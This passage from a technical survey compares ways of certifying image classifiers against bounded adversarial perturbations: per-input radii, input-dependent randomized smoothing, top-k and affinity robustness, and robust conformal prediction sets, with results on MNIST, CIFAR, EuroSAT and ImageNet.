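This theory does not guarantee a perfect fit to the training labels, because a consistent method overrides the labels of mislabelled points. It also does not provide certificates for real data, because the regions depend on the unknown distribution. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri cite customized adversarial training and MMA training, two methods that train neural networks with a different radius at each point, but describe that work as largely empirical.

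### When the true class changes inside the safe region

A fixed radius can be too large even where no safe regions overlap. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based errors, in which a perturbation changes the true class but not the classifier's label. If such a perturbation is within the certified radius, the error is certain because the certificate guarantees that the label stays the same.

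They tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within that radius. Forty people then labelled the results. The model kept its original label on 96% of the altered images, but its labels matched the people's on only 63%. For 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, its labels matched the people's 12% of the time.

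A radius of 0.4 is too large for the MNIST training images, since the closest pair allows at most 0.368. But at 0.3, people still changed their label for 21% of the images altered by the program and 26% of those altered by hand. Separation between training points therefore does not show that a radius preserves the true class. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits, so even an unlimited supply of such digits might not include the altered images.

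Such a model can still do well on ordinary test images by relying on features that are robust but irrelevant to the true class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit eight fairly well and is robust to perturbations of 0.4.

Giving each point its own radius reduces these errors if the nearest training point of another class is a good guide to where the true class changes. It cannot correct for a distance measure that matches meaning poorly. In one ImageNet example, an ℓ2 perturbation of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so any ℓ2 ball around the original image that includes the noise also includes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs of the same true class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as classifying every input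 correctly.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

Randomized smoothing certifies a different radius at each input, but its fixed noise level σ limits how large that radius can be. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) adjust σ at each input to maximize the certified radius.

The usual certificate assumes that the votes at the original and perturbed inputs use the same σ, so it is unsound when the system can choose a different σ for each. If the system chooses 0.5 at the original input and 0.25 at the perturbed one, the second vote comes from a different smoothed classifier, to which the certificate does not apply. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about other methods whose noise depends on the perturbed input.

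Alfarra and colleagues restore soundness by storing every earlier input with its label and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, it takes the stored label. If the input falls outside that region but its own region overlaps it, the system shrinks the new region. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 1 apart, and each would have a radius of 0.8 on its own. Whichever arrives first keeps 0.8, and the other gets 0.2. The guarantee therefore depends on the order of the inputs, although Alfarra and colleagues never encountered such a conflict in their experiments.

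In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) derived a certificate that allows σ to vary only very slightly within the certified region. For a CIFAR-10 image with a vote probability of 0.999, the certificate cannot cover a perturbed input whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original's. For ImageNet, the limit is 99.4%.

The limit is so strict because the length of a noise vector in N dimensions is almost always close to σ√N. With 3,072 dimensions, the length is about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and about 24.9 for σ = 0.45, each with a spread of only about 0.3. A worst-case base classifier can use this difference in length to output different labels at the two noise levels.

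Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by certifying the choice of σ as well as the label. σ is then constant inside the certified ball, so the system behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier there. The two certificates' failure probabilities add up, so each gets half of the allowed error rate. Sun and colleagues formalized their proofs in Lean.

The method adds about 60% to the certification time. It covers a wider range of radii, but it is not better at every radius. On CIFAR-10, it certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at radius 1.75. An existing classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 49.5% at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.75.

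### Sets of classes that stay the same

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, keep the fixed radius but allow more than one label. Suppose a network gives an image scores of 3.0 for "leopard", 2.8 for "jaguar" and 1.0 for "dog", and a perturbation of size ε can change the gap between any two scores by at most 0.5. An attacker can raise "jaguar" above "leopard" but cannot raise "dog" above either. The network can therefore certify the set {leopard, jaguar} but not a single label.

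This property is called top-k robustness. The k highest-scoring classes stay the same within distance ε, though their order may change. Here k is 2. Requiring k = 2 for every image would sometimes be harder than requiring a single fixed label. If the scores were 3.0 for "leopard", 1.2 for "jaguar" and 1.0 for "dog", "leopard" would be safe in first place, but "dog" could overtake "jaguar" for second.

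A network is relaxed top-K robust at a point if, for some k up to a chosen maximum K, its set of top k labels stays the same under every allowed perturbation. Leino and Fredrikson adapt the GloRo Net's reject score so that the network returns ⊥ only if it can't certify this for any such k. The check takes little more computation than an ordinary evaluation.

Affinity robustness also restricts which classes may appear together. A developer might allow {leopard, jaguar} but not {leopard, dog}. The table gives results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes, and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five.

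| Data set | Requirement | Certified and correct | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Up to three labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | Highways and rivers may join other classes | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to five labels | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels from one group | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One label | 22.4% | 63.9% |
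| Tiny-ImageNet | Up to five labels | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain in the third column comes from easier scoring, because an answer counts as correct if the true label is anywhere in the largest certified set. But the sets often make sense. The single-label network rejected 39% of EuroSAT's highway images, and the network with up to three labels certified 72% of those rejected images. Some of them showed a road through fields, and their certified sets included both "highway" and "annual crop".

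Sets can also resolve a conflict between training points. At any input, the top two classes include the top class, the top three include the top two, and so on. If two safe regions overlap, the set certified throughout one must therefore contain the set certified throughout the other. For example, a cat image can keep {cat} throughout its region while a nearby dog image gets {cat, dog} throughout its own. If cat and dog are the only classes, {cat, dog} rules nothing out.

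### Sets that contain the true label with a stated probability

Conformal prediction also returns a set of labels, but it guarantees how often the set contains the true label. It uses labelled calibration examples held out from training. A score s(x, y) measures how badly label y fits input x, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gives y. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold t is the 90th smallest of the 99 true-label scores. For a new input, the method returns every label with a score of at most t.

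If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is at most t with probability at least 90%. This argument fails if the new example is perturbed. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets lose their guarantee under bounded ℓ2 perturbations, and proposed a version based on randomized smoothing.

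Robust conformal prediction makes the sets large enough to allow for the attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the common strategy as replacing each score with its worst case over the allowed perturbations. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, do this with a Lipschitz bound. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the method returns every label y with

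s(x, y) − L·ε ≤ t.

Suppose t is 0.35, L·ε is 0.1, and the true label scores 0.30 on the clean image. An attacker can raise that score to at most 0.40. Subtracting 0.1 brings it back to at most 0.30, which is below t, so the label stays in the set. In the same way, any label that the ordinary method would return for the clean input is in the robust set for every perturbed version of that input. For a new example, the robust set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 90%, whatever perturbation of size ε or less the attacker chooses.

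This probability is an average over examples, so a method could satisfy the guarantee by always missing the hardest 10% of images. The guarantee also does not apply to the training points, because the network has already fitted their labels. But if a training point's true label scores at most t, the Lipschitz bound proves that this label stays in the set throughout the ball of radius ε around the point.

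On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a target of 90%, Massena and colleagues obtained sets that averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels. The sets contained the true label 97.4% of the time, so they were larger than the target required. CAS, a smoothing method, used 1,024 noisy copies per image and returned all 1,000 labels every time, which is no more informative than abstaining.

This comparison understates what smoothing can do. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, note that CAS and similar methods needed about 10,000 copies to return acceptably small sets. Their own method uses a single noisy copy of each calibration example and each new input. They show that if the sets contain the true label with probability c on clean inputs, a perturbation of size r can lower this to no less than

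Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ).

To guarantee 90% coverage at r = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the method calibrates for 96.3%. On ImageNet, its label sets were about as small as those of BinCP, a newer smoothing method, when BinCP used 64 to 128 noisy copies of each image. The method processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies needed almost six hours. The guarantee averages over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

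Zargarbashi and colleagues also warn that average set size can be misleading. A method that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest averages about 500 labels, but it may be more useful than a method that always returns 100. They therefore also report how many sets have fewer than five labels.

A developer can also keep the smaller ordinary sets and calculate a bound on how often they miss the true label under attack. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in two earlier bounds of this kind and corrected it by using separate evaluation examples. Their bounds hold for all perturbation sizes at once.

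### Two points closer than 2r

Suppose again that a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 1 on a line, that r is 0.7, and that other classes exist elsewhere. The table shows one possible outcome for each approach, though the conformal sets could be larger in practice.

| Approach | Output | Guarantee for the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | "Cat" below 0.3, "dog" above 0.7, ⊥ between | No wrong label within 0.7, and the same label for movements below 0.3 |
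| Separate radii | "Cat" below 0.5, "dog" above | The same label for movements below 0.5 |
| Top-2 set | {cat, dog} throughout both regions | The same pair within 0.7 |
| Robust conformal set | {cat} below 0.3, {dog} above 0.7, {cat, dog} between | "Cat" stays in the set within 0.7 |

Only separate radii always give a single label, and they offer no protection beyond the smaller radius. Moving the boundary can give the cat a radius of 0.7, but the dog's radius is then less than 0.3. The conformal set changes at the same places as the output with rejection, but between those places it still rules out every class except cat and dog.

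The approaches also differ in how confident the classifier can be. With separate radii, the regions no longer overlap, so the classifier can give the right label a probability close to 1 throughout both. If the classifier returns sets of labels instead, the regions of radius 0.7 still overlap. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" cannot add up to more than 1 in the overlap, but a set can contain both labels with a probability of 0.5 each.

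If the two points are identical but have different recorded labels, neither separate radii nor rejection can resolve the conflict. A set can contain both labels, but we still wouldn't know which is correct.
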